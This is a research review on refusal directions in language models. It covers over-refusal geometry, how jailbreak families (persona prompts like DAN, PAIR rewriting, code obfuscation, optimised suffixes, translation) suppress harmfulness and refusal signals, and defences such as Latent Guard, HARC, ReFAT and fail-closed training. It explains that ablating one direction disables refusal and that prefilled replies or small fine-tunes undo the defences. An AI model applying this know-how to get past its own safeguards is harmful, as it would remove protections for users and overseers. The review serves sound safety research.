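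The gap is much smaller in other models, with 79% and 75% in Qwen2.5 7B and 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B. The claim that over-refusal occupies more dimensions is therefore well supported only for Llama. Maskey and colleagues also found that it took more dimensions to account for 80% of the variance in activations for wrongly refused prompts. But these prompts came from several tasks, so the extra dimensions may reflect differences between the tasks rather than refusal.

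Joad and colleagues provide some independent support in an appendix, where they computed directions from harmless prompts that a model had actually refused. A direction from 23 such XSTest prompts had a cosine of 0.53 with their harmful-refusal direction, but only 0.15 with an over-refusal direction from a different pool of prompts. Over-refusals in one collection may therefore resemble refusals of harmful prompts more than they resemble over-refusals in another collection.

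### Kind of refusal or topic of the prompt?

A difference-in-means direction computed from hate-speech prompts could reflect their subject as well as the reason for refusing them. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label each prompt's subject without seeing which set it came from. The labels fell into 18 domains. Each of the 11 sets covered many domains, and all of them included politics and law.

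This rules out a one-to-one match between sets and subjects, but topic could still have an effect. If violence makes up 40% of one set and 5% of another, their averages will differ along any direction that represents violence. The labels also don't cover the form of the request. Whatever their subject, incomplete requests lack a piece of information, and unsupported ones often mention images or audio.

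The second check held the subject of the prompts fixed. A language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to compute a direction so that they invited a different kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts, used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts, and counted how many responses gave the new reason for refusing.

| Original prompts → rewritten prompts | Before steering | After steering |
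|---|---|---|
| Safety → missing capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety → missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety → unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information → safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing capability → safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format → safety | 26 | 30 |

They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusal. But only the first rewriting had a large effect, and increases of 4 to 7 responses out of 50 could be due to chance. The comparison is also with an unsteered model, but steering with the original direction would be a better baseline because it would show what the rewriting itself changed.

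*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for topic more carefully. It used 213 groups of four prompts with the same subject and format. In each group, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, and another asks for something unsafe or private. The other two are harmless versions of these, with minimal changes. For example, all four might ask how to find a phone number but differ in whose number it is.

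The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where they were most alike. Each direction was computed with its own harmless prompts, so a shared average of harmless prompts can't explain the similarity. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and an orthogonal remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. For unit vectors with cosine c, this length is √((1 − c)/2), so the split adds no new evidence. It does make the cosines easier to interpret, since only 10–15% of each direction's squared length is specific to its kind of refusal.

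A classifier trained on safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance. The directions may therefore be similar but not interchangeable.

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The part specific to knowledge refusals stayed small until the last layers, where it increased suddenly, and steering along the specific parts changed the reason the model gave. Activations tend to grow in late layers, which could exaggerate the increase, but the order fits the other evidence that directions affect how a model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. It also suggests that Joad and colleagues' lower cosines come partly from differences between their prompts.

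Training can also make kinds of refusal easier to control separately. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained a model to mark each refusal with one of five special tokens, one per CoCoNot category. Suppressing a category's token or changing the threshold for producing it then adjusted that kind of refusal on its own.

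## How different jailbreaks change the safety directions

A jailbreak could work by hiding a request's harm from the model or by preventing the refusal that would normally follow. Because models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, researchers can look for either effect by measuring how strongly a model's activations on a jailbreak prompt point along each direction.

Most of the jailbreaks studied this way belong to four families. In persona framing, the attacker asks the model to play a character who ignores the model's usual rules. Rewriting rephrases the request to make it seem acceptable, either once with persuasive arguments or repeatedly in response to the model's replies. Code obfuscation presents the request as a programming task. Optimised suffixes are strings that a search program finds and adds to the end of a request.

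### Optimised suffixes

Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix that worked on many requests in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The optimised suffix lowered the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes had much less effect, so the extra length doesn't explain the drop.

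They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Each head is a part of an attention step that draws information from particular earlier tokens. When the optimised suffix was present, these heads attended less to the request and more to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction.

This evidence comes from one suffix in one small model. It also doesn't show whether the model still represented the request as harmful, because Arditi and colleagues measured a single direction that may track both harm and refusal.

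### Harm recognition can survive a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasion, and templates that place the request inside prewritten text, often with a persona. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion could lower both scores.

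The share of successful jailbreaks with a positive harmfulness score varied between models:

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% |

Persuasion hid harm most effectively in the two Llama models, but templates did so in Qwen2. Even with persuasion, most successful prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen2 had a positive score. An attack's family is therefore only a rough guide to how it works on a given model.

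Zhao and colleagues measure the harmfulness score at the last token of the user's message, which in suffix jailbreaks is part of the suffix. A meaningless suffix might resemble the harmful requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Adding the same suffixes to harmless requests would show how much of the score comes from the suffix itself.

### Three attacks on two axes

Chua and colleagues measured the same two signals for one attack from each of three families. They used DAN for persona framing, PAIR for iterative rewriting and CodeAttack for code obfuscation. They included only prompts that succeeded. The results for Llama 3.1 8B come from layer 27 of 32.

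| Attack | Harmfulness direction, Llama | Refusal direction, Llama | Both directions, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Moderate to high, close to plain harmful requests |
| Iterative rewriting | Negative | Active | Moderate to high, further from plain harmful requests |
| Code obfuscation | Near zero | Near zero | Similar to harmless requests |

Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both directions before the model begins its reply. In Llama, the three attacks fall in clearly different places. But rewriting doesn't fit easily with the idea that models comply because the refusal signal is low, since the rewritten prompts succeeded while the refusal direction was active.

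The pattern is less clear in Qwen, where persona framing did not simply remove the refusal signal. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of rewriting in Qwen. One has moderate to high values on both axes, while the other, based on all layers, has a negative harmfulness signal in both Llama and Qwen. Only code obfuscation had similar results in the two models.

### One direction under six attacks

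Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a more uniform effect. They measured how strongly activations pointed along a single difference-in-means refusal direction, averaged across layers, for 200 harmful requests and for versions of them produced by six attacks. The attacks included optimised suffixes, iterative rewriting, persuasion, human-written jailbreaks and scrambling the request's text. All six lowered the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

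Coalson and Hong also found that ablating this direction was enough to disable refusal in four models. They conclude that the attacks all succeed partly by suppressing it. However, an attack can lower the average without succeeding often. In each of the five models they attacked, at least one of the six attacks succeeded on fewer than 8% of requests. In Llama 3 8B, an attack that evolves prompts by automated search never succeeded.

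The average drop could combine a large drop on the few prompts that succeeded with a small one on the rest. Comparing successful and failed prompts from the same attack would show whether the size of the drop predicts success.

Attacks also differ in which directions they lower. Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama 3 8B to spread refusal over several directions, five of which were clearly active on harmful requests. Optimised suffixes lowered all five by 10–15%. Iterative rewriting and the evolved prompts lowered the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. Measuring a single refusal direction would not reveal these differences or the secondary directions that respond to particular cues.

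### Why the results for rewriting disagree

Chua and colleagues found that the refusal direction was active on rewritten prompts, whereas Coalson and Hong found that its activation was reduced. Both could be right if they used different baselines. For example, if the average projection onto the direction is 0 for harmless prompts, 10 for plain harmful ones and 4 for rewritten ones, then rewriting lowers the projection by 60% but leaves it clearly above the harmless level.

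The choice of layer may also matter. An attack could lower the refusal signal in the middle layers, which would lower the average across layers, while leaving it high at layer 27. But Chua and colleagues report that each attack's pattern also holds in nearby layers, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Rewriting attacks also differ in the text they produce. Zhao and colleagues used persuasive techniques to rephrase each request. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target model's replies, so it can produce quite different prompts for Llama and Qwen from the same request.

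The negative harmfulness signal could partly be an effect of punctuation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variance in projections onto the direction. The direction apparently separated words from punctuation, since 84% of the harmful requests used to compute it ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

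Chua and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the collections that Chang and colleagues used. If rewritten prompts end in a full stop more often than AdvBench requests do, they could score as less harmful even if the model detects their harmful content. Chua and colleagues instead suggest that rewritten requests score lower because they resemble educational or safety-related text. The punctuation explanation fits the results better, because some of the strongest negative signals were in layers 0 to 4, where the model has had few layers in which to combine the last token with the rest of the prompt.

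The same problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' results for persuasion. Chang and colleagues' models have only 1 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in the larger models. Comparing prompts that end in the same token would remove the effect.

### Harm recognition during the reply

Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned once the model began to answer. In Llama, replies to persona-framed and rewritten prompts scored about as high on the reply's harmfulness direction as replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to code-obfuscated prompts scored lower, but still above harmless replies. The pattern was similar in Qwen. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful.

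The conclusion is plausible because an obfuscated request may have hidden what is explicit in the reply. But Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. The model may also have detected the harm in the rewritten requests from the start, if punctuation lowered the earlier score.

Replies to successful persona-framed and rewritten prompts scored high on the reply's refusal direction, which was also unexpected. This direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so harmful answers should score low on it. Chua and colleagues interpret the high scores as a refusal signal that comes too late to change the reply. One could test this by adding the same signal earlier in the reply and seeing whether the model stops.

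Ablation could also explain the high scores, because it was used to obtain the harmful answers that define the direction. If the direction partly separates normal runs from ablated ones, any reply from an unmodified model would score higher, whether or not the model was about to refuse.

### When a lower projection is a cause

In nearly all these results, successful jailbreaks coincide with lower projections. This correlation is partly built in, because activations at the last template token reflect the reply the model is about to give. If researchers select prompts that the model will answer, those prompts should resemble harmless requests at that position, whatever caused the model to answer. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies, which had often interpreted this resemblance as a sign that the model no longer represented the prompts as harmful.

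Ablation experiments don't show that a particular jailbreak works by lowering the refusal signal. Ablation removes the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, while a jailbreak changes many other parts of the activation and usually lowers the projection without removing it.

Two interventions would test whether the drop in projection causes the jailbreak to succeed. The first is to run a successful jailbreak and restore the projection to its level for the plain request. If the model then refuses, the jailbreak depended on the drop. The second is to run the plain request and lower the projection only as far as the jailbreak did. If the model complies, the drop alone is enough to make it comply.

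Each change has to be as large as the one the jailbreak made, and equally large changes along random directions would serve as a control.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

Studies of jailbreaks usually test one trained copy of each model, so some of their disagreements could come from chance events in training. To measure how much this matters, Chang and colleagues started with base models trained on 25 collections of text, with three pretraining runs for each collection. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

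Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated these profiles between models and corrected for the noise that comes from having only 20 responses:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other. For a typical pair of models from the same pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

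| What the two models share | Average correlation of profiles | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same training data, different runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A prompt counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Changing the pretraining run made far more difference than also changing the data. Repeating a run with the same random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, barely helped. The resulting models correlated at only 0.844, probably because small numerical differences between runs grow during training.

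The most effective jailbreak also often differed between models. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A finding that one family of jailbreaks is especially effective may therefore hold only for the copy of the model that researchers tested.

The overall success rate of jailbreaks depends more on the data than on the pretraining run. The data accounted for 49% of the variation between models' average non-refusal rates and the pretraining run accounted for 32%, though both estimates have wide intervals.

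The automatic judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. But the judge's errors do not fully explain the difference between profiles. When two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, the correlation between profiles was still 0.156 higher within the same run than across different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

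### Ablating and moving the refusal direction

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the refusal direction was the source of these differences, using 12 models from three pretraining runs on the same data. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction in three of the models changed that rate by at most 2.5 points. On jailbreak prompts, ablating the refusal direction raised the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 96%. Nearly every jailbreak then works, so little remains of the pattern that distinguished one run's profile from another's.

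The refusal directions of models from the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between runs the average was −0.021, about the same as for random directions. Ablating a direction from another run had almost no effect.

Each run develops its own arrangement of directions, so Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation that lined up two models' activations on the same prompts. After rotation, a direction from another run had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, the effect was only 4%. Directions from separate models can be nearly orthogonal and still serve the same function.

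The projection onto the refusal direction also helped explain which prompts each model refused. For two models from different runs of the same data, Chang and colleagues correlated the difference in projection on each prompt with the difference in refusal rate. At the last prompt token in layer 13, this correlation was 0.575 across 72 pairs. At a slightly earlier token in layer 11, which they had chosen before seeing any correlations, it was 0.306. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about how closely the refusal direction tracks vulnerability, just because they measured the projection at different tokens and layers.

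The most direct causal test was a transplant. Chang and colleagues took a model M and, for each jailbreak prompt, set its projection to match that of a model O from another run. Because the two models' projections have different scales, they first converted each to a standard score z, the number of standard deviations from that model's average. They then changed M's activations by

h′ = h + σ_M (z_O − z_M) r_M

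where r_M is M's own refusal direction and σ_M is the standard deviation of its projections. They applied the change at layer 13, from the last prompt token onwards. O contributed only one number per prompt.

To see how far M's profile moved towards O's, they calculated

closure = [corr(M′, O) − corr(M, O)] / [corr(M, T) − corr(M, O)]

Here M′ is the edited model and T is another model from M's pretraining run. If M and O correlate at 0.82, the edit raises this to 0.90, and M and T correlate at 0.98, the closure is (0.90 − 0.82) / (0.98 − 0.82) = 0.5.

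Closure averaged 0.49 over 12 pairings and ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. M's average non-refusal rate changed by at most 1.4 points, so the transplant mainly changed which jailbreaks worked rather than how many. When Chang and colleagues assigned O's values to the wrong prompts, the profiles moved apart and closure was −1.23. A transplant at the earlier position in layer 11 gave a closure of only 0.03.

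This is much better causal evidence than a lower average projection, because the changes were about as large as the natural differences between models and were specific to each prompt. The projection evidently influences which jailbreaks M refuses. But O's projection may already reflect O's decision about a prompt, in which case the transplant partly copies that decision into M. The transplant also doesn't explain why the same jailbreak lowers the projection in one run and not in another.

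The projection contained information beyond an early prediction of the next word. When Chang and colleagues controlled for a logit-lens estimate of whether the reply would begin with a refusal, the correlation at layer 13 fell only from 0.575 to 0.528. Half of the difference between profiles remains unexplained and could involve other directions, layers or token positions. The transplant also covered models trained on only one of the 25 collections.

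### Requests in other languages

Translating a request can be enough to jailbreak a model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of them in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba.

Refusal directions nevertheless transferred well between languages. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in the other languages. In three models, directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in languages where the models normally refused. Even in Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%, so its refusals in Yoruba seem to depend on much the same direction.

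Wang and colleagues report that the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts are often less clearly separated outside English. They suggest that this weakens the refusal signal. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found a similar pattern with matched harmful and harmless requests in 18 languages. The two groups formed distinct clusters in languages with plenty of training data, such as Spanish and Chinese, but overlapped more in languages with less, and were hardly separated in Guaraní.

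A model may still detect harm when its activations for harmful and harmless requests cluster poorly. Linear classifiers distinguished the two well in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, even under conditions where jailbreaks often succeeded. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the harm without producing a strong enough refusal signal. However, they took activations from the last template token, where a model's upcoming reply affects how prompts cluster. If a model complies with both harmful and harmless Swahili requests, that alone could bring the clusters together. Measuring activations at the end of the request, with the last token held constant, would help show whether poor separation causes compliance or results from it.

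## Defences that train or monitor several safety directions

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a developer could monitor the harmfulness signal instead of relying on the model to refuse. Another defence retrains the model to produce both the harmfulness and the refusal signal on harmful requests, and a third retrains it to keep refusing even when its refusal directions are removed.

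### Monitoring the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a classifier called Latent Guard, which needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It classifies a request as harmful if the request's average score across all layers is positive. The model already computes the activations the classifier uses, so the check needs no second model and finishes before the reply begins.

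They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that Meta trained on many labelled examples. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks: optimised suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| Successful jailbreaks: persuasion | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
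| Successful jailbreaks: templates | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its lead was largest on persuasion prompts, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them.

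The test prompts resembled Latent Guard's own examples, which probably helped it. Zhao and colleagues took some of its harmful examples and many of the accepted harmful requests in the test from SORRY-Bench, and they took harmless prompts for both sets from XSTest. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 47% of unsafe prompts and 93% of safe ones. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard did worse on both, at 32–34% and 80–84%. The Llama 2 version flagged 73% of unsafe prompts but also nearly two thirds of the safe ones.

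Latent Guard also did badly on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Llama Guard 3 detected 50–94% of harmful texts, depending on the category, while the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard detected 20–53%. Adding a few dozen harmful examples from the category under test raised Latent Guard's detection rates to 83–96%. But these figures cover only harmful texts, and the extra harmful examples could make the classifier flag more harmless ones.

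Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples, and harmfulness scores barely changed. Latent Guard would therefore still flag the requests that those models had learned to answer. This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. It doesn't help with a downloaded model, because anyone who can change the weights can also switch off the classifier. The fine-tuning targeted the model's replies rather than the harmfulness signal, and Zhao and colleagues report no test of prompts optimised to lower that signal.

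### Training harmfulness and refusal together

Chua and colleagues call their training method HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. They reasoned that many jailbreaks suppress one of the two signals and leave the other active, so a model that refused when either signal was active would be harder to attack.

For a harmful prompt, let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the request. Let p_ref be the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the last template token. The loss is

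L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. A similar loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the reply's own two directions. It is meant to catch attacks that trigger the harm signal only during the reply.

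The objective has two more terms. One trains the model to produce refusal text on harmful prompts. The other, with ten times the weight, penalises changes in the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts, measured by KL divergence.

HARC applies the coupling losses only in the layers that score highest for the four-direction structure, which separates harmfulness from refusal. It starts with two layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps, so that early training disturbs the geometry only slightly. The four layers are 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5 7B.

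Training also changes the activations, so a direction computed at the start gradually stops matching what it was meant to measure. Every 200 steps, HARC computes fresh directions from the current model and blends them with the old ones:

v_new = normalise(0.7 v_old + 0.3 v_fresh)

Blending prevents a temporary change in the activations from moving the target too far.

The loss is a sum of separate terms that each raise or lower one signal, so despite its name, it doesn't make either signal depend on the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that any coupling arises only indirectly during training. The two prompt directions did become much more similar in the trained layers. The reply loss may also miss its purpose, because the harmful training prompts are paired with refusals. If the loss uses those refusals, it strengthens the harm signal while the model is refusing rather than while it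 is writing a harmful answer.

### What HARC changed

Chua and colleagues tested four attacks. They call their measure an attack success rate, but according to the appendix it is an average harmfulness grade, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful, or that every reply gave general information with a warning.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
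|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Over-refusal on CoCoNot | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Mean of five capability tests | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

Attack success fell by nearly 80% in both models, and the other measures barely worsened. Another method, RepBend, reduced attack success to 0.078 on Llama, but the resulting model refused 88% of harmless XSTest prompts.

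Over-refusal increased more in the larger models. On CoCoNot, it rose from 0.020 to 0.074 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.027 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. Mean attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in the Llama model and from 0.523 to 0.148 in the Qwen model.

Chua and colleagues trained versions without some of the terms to see which part of the training mattered. These scores are averages over three of the four attacks, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

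| Training | Llama attack success | Llama over-refusal | Qwen attack success | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Refusal text and KL term | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Both, plus prompt loss | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Both, plus reply loss | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

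All the trained versions used the same data. The version trained with refusal text and the KL term, but no directions, achieved about 70% of HARC's reduction in attack success on Llama and half on Qwen. Much of the gain therefore comes from ordinary training on the same examples, and the rest comes from the losses on the directions.

The prompt loss alone was as effective against attacks as the full method on Llama, and slightly more effective on Qwen. Chua and colleagues argue that using both positions is still worthwhile because it gives the lowest over-refusal. On Llama, it lowers over-refusal from 0.039 to 0.035, or by about one prompt in 250. They also don't report a version that strengthens only the refusal signal, so the results show that shaping these activations helps but don't establish that linking harmfulness to refusal helps.

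### Where HARC fails

Training barely reduced the success rate of code obfuscation attacks, which fell from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5 7B. After training, the activations for obfuscated prompts still resembled those for harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say gives almost no training signal when an activation is orthogonal to both directions. But the gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to the activation h has length √(1 − cos²)/‖h‖, which is largest when the cosine is 0. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training prompts apparently included no requests disguised as code, so the model never learned to treat them as harmful. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the directions.

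Adding preference training (DPO) after HARC had opposite effects in the two models. It lowered mean attack success from 0.092 to 0.015 in Llama but raised it from 0.133 to 0.260 in Qwen, where the success rate of iterative rewriting rose from 0.140 to 0.350. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Later training meant to make a model safer can evidently undo part of the defence.

Deliberate fine-tuning undoes HARC completely. About 160 harmful examples returned the Llama model to its original behaviour, roughly as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes activations more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC preserves capability and is easy to reverse because it changes only a small part of the activation space.

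The attack prompts also came from published collections, and none were generated against the defended models. The evaluation included no adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. The scores therefore show how HARC handles existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who could adjust prompts to the trained model might do considerably better.

### Ordinary models have no backup

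Coalson and Hong first tested whether a model would still refuse after losing one of the several directions that can affect refusal. They ablated the difference-in-means direction in four ordinary chat models and gave them 200 harmful requests without any jailbreak.

| Model | Attack success, unmodified | Attack success, one direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% |
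| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% |

These models' other refusal directions, if they had any, didn't make up for the loss. Coalson and Hong call this fail-open, because the model complies when one part of its safety mechanism fails. It corresponds to the series arrangement, in which removing any one direction stops the model from refusing.

Jailbreaks seem to work by lowering a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) took prompts that had succeeded in four attacks and reset this projection to its average for requests without an attack. This disabled all four attacks, but the experiment had no control with random directions.

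Coalson and Hong ran that control for one attack, which scrambles the order of the words. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests to a version of Gemma 2 9B with additional refusal training, and lowered the activation along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that activation cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

### Training with one direction removed

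If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. ReFAT, a method from Yu and colleagues, removes the refusal direction from the activations on some harmful prompts during training and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains on harmless prompts, leaving the direction in place, so that the model keeps giving helpful answers. It recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. After training, the model runs normally, with the direction left in place.

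ReFAT is a low-compute form of adversarial training, which normally searches for the most damaging attack at each step. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst possible change to the activations. But they compared the refusal direction with only 99 random directions, and almost any direction related to refusal should do more damage than those.

Their control for training data is more convincing. They trained each model on the same examples without removing the direction. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rates were as follows:

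| Model | Before training | Same data, no removal | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 9% |

The data alone explains none of the improvement in Llama 3, about a third in Gemma and more than half in Mistral. Removing the direction during training accounts for the rest. However, removing this particular direction may not be essential. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which searches for the change to the activations that most encourages a harmful reply, brought Llama 3's average down to 9%, though it needed many more computations per step.

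ReFAT still failed on some optimised suffixes, often ones that led the model to reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, so it may not capture how the model represents harm in other kinds of text.

DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also trains the model to go back to refusing after it has started to comply. Most of the reported attack success rates against it are close to zero, but code obfuscation, the kind of attack that HARC handled worst, still succeeded in 73.5% of cases on one model.

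### Fail-closed alignment

Both methods train the model to cope without one direction at a time. The model could respond by moving refusal to a new direction, which would then become the single point of failure. Coalson and Hong tried to prevent this by keeping every earlier direction out of reach:

1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing. They used the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues and required each new direction to lie at least partly outside the span of the earlier ones.
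2. Remove that direction and all earlier ones from the activations on harmful prompts, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts despite the removal, while keeping its output on harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in total, then keep the version that did best on a separate set of attacks.

The directions found in different rounds need not be orthogonal, so removing them one after another doesn't work. Suppose the first two are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 1, 3). Removing the first leaves (0, 1, 3). Removing the second from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong avoid this by computing orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space, placing them in the columns of a matrix Q, and removing everything in that space at once:

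h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, this gives (0, 0, 3), which has no component along either direction.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts. Each model generated its own training replies, because replies from another model could teach it a new style along with the refusals.

The average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6% across six attacks and five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the attacks optimised their prompts against each defended model, which makes this a harder test than HARC's. DeepRefusal averaged 3.3% when retested under the same conditions. LAT averaged 2.1%, but its difference from 1.6% was not statistically significant. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

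The models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts, compared with 70.5–77.8% for the other defences and about 95% for the original models. The 88.5% is an average over ordinary instructions, where compliance stayed above 96%, and XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. Compliance on XSTest ranged from 46% in Llama 2 7B, which had complied with 72% before training, to 96% in Qwen2.5 14B.

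Some attacks still worked. Scrambling the word order succeeded on 21.5% of requests in Gemma 2 9B, while LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced that rate to zero. When an attacker could write the first words of the reply, Llama 3 8B complied with more than 83% of harmful requests. Coalson and Hong tested only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and they say the method may not carry over directly to models that write it out first.

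### Are the new directions independent?

Coalson and Hong conclude that the trained models have several causally independent refusal directions. Their evidence comes mainly from Llama 3 8B. Adding any one of five directions made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, and three of those five each made it refuse more than 90%. They also ablated the ten directions cumulatively, and attack success on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1% with all ten removed.

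For comparison, they trained another version in which each round removed only the newest direction. This version also had five directions that could induce refusal, but ablating all ten directions raised its attack success from 0% to 97%. Although the ability to induce refusal was similar in both versions, only the version trained with all earlier directions removed could still resist attacks without them.

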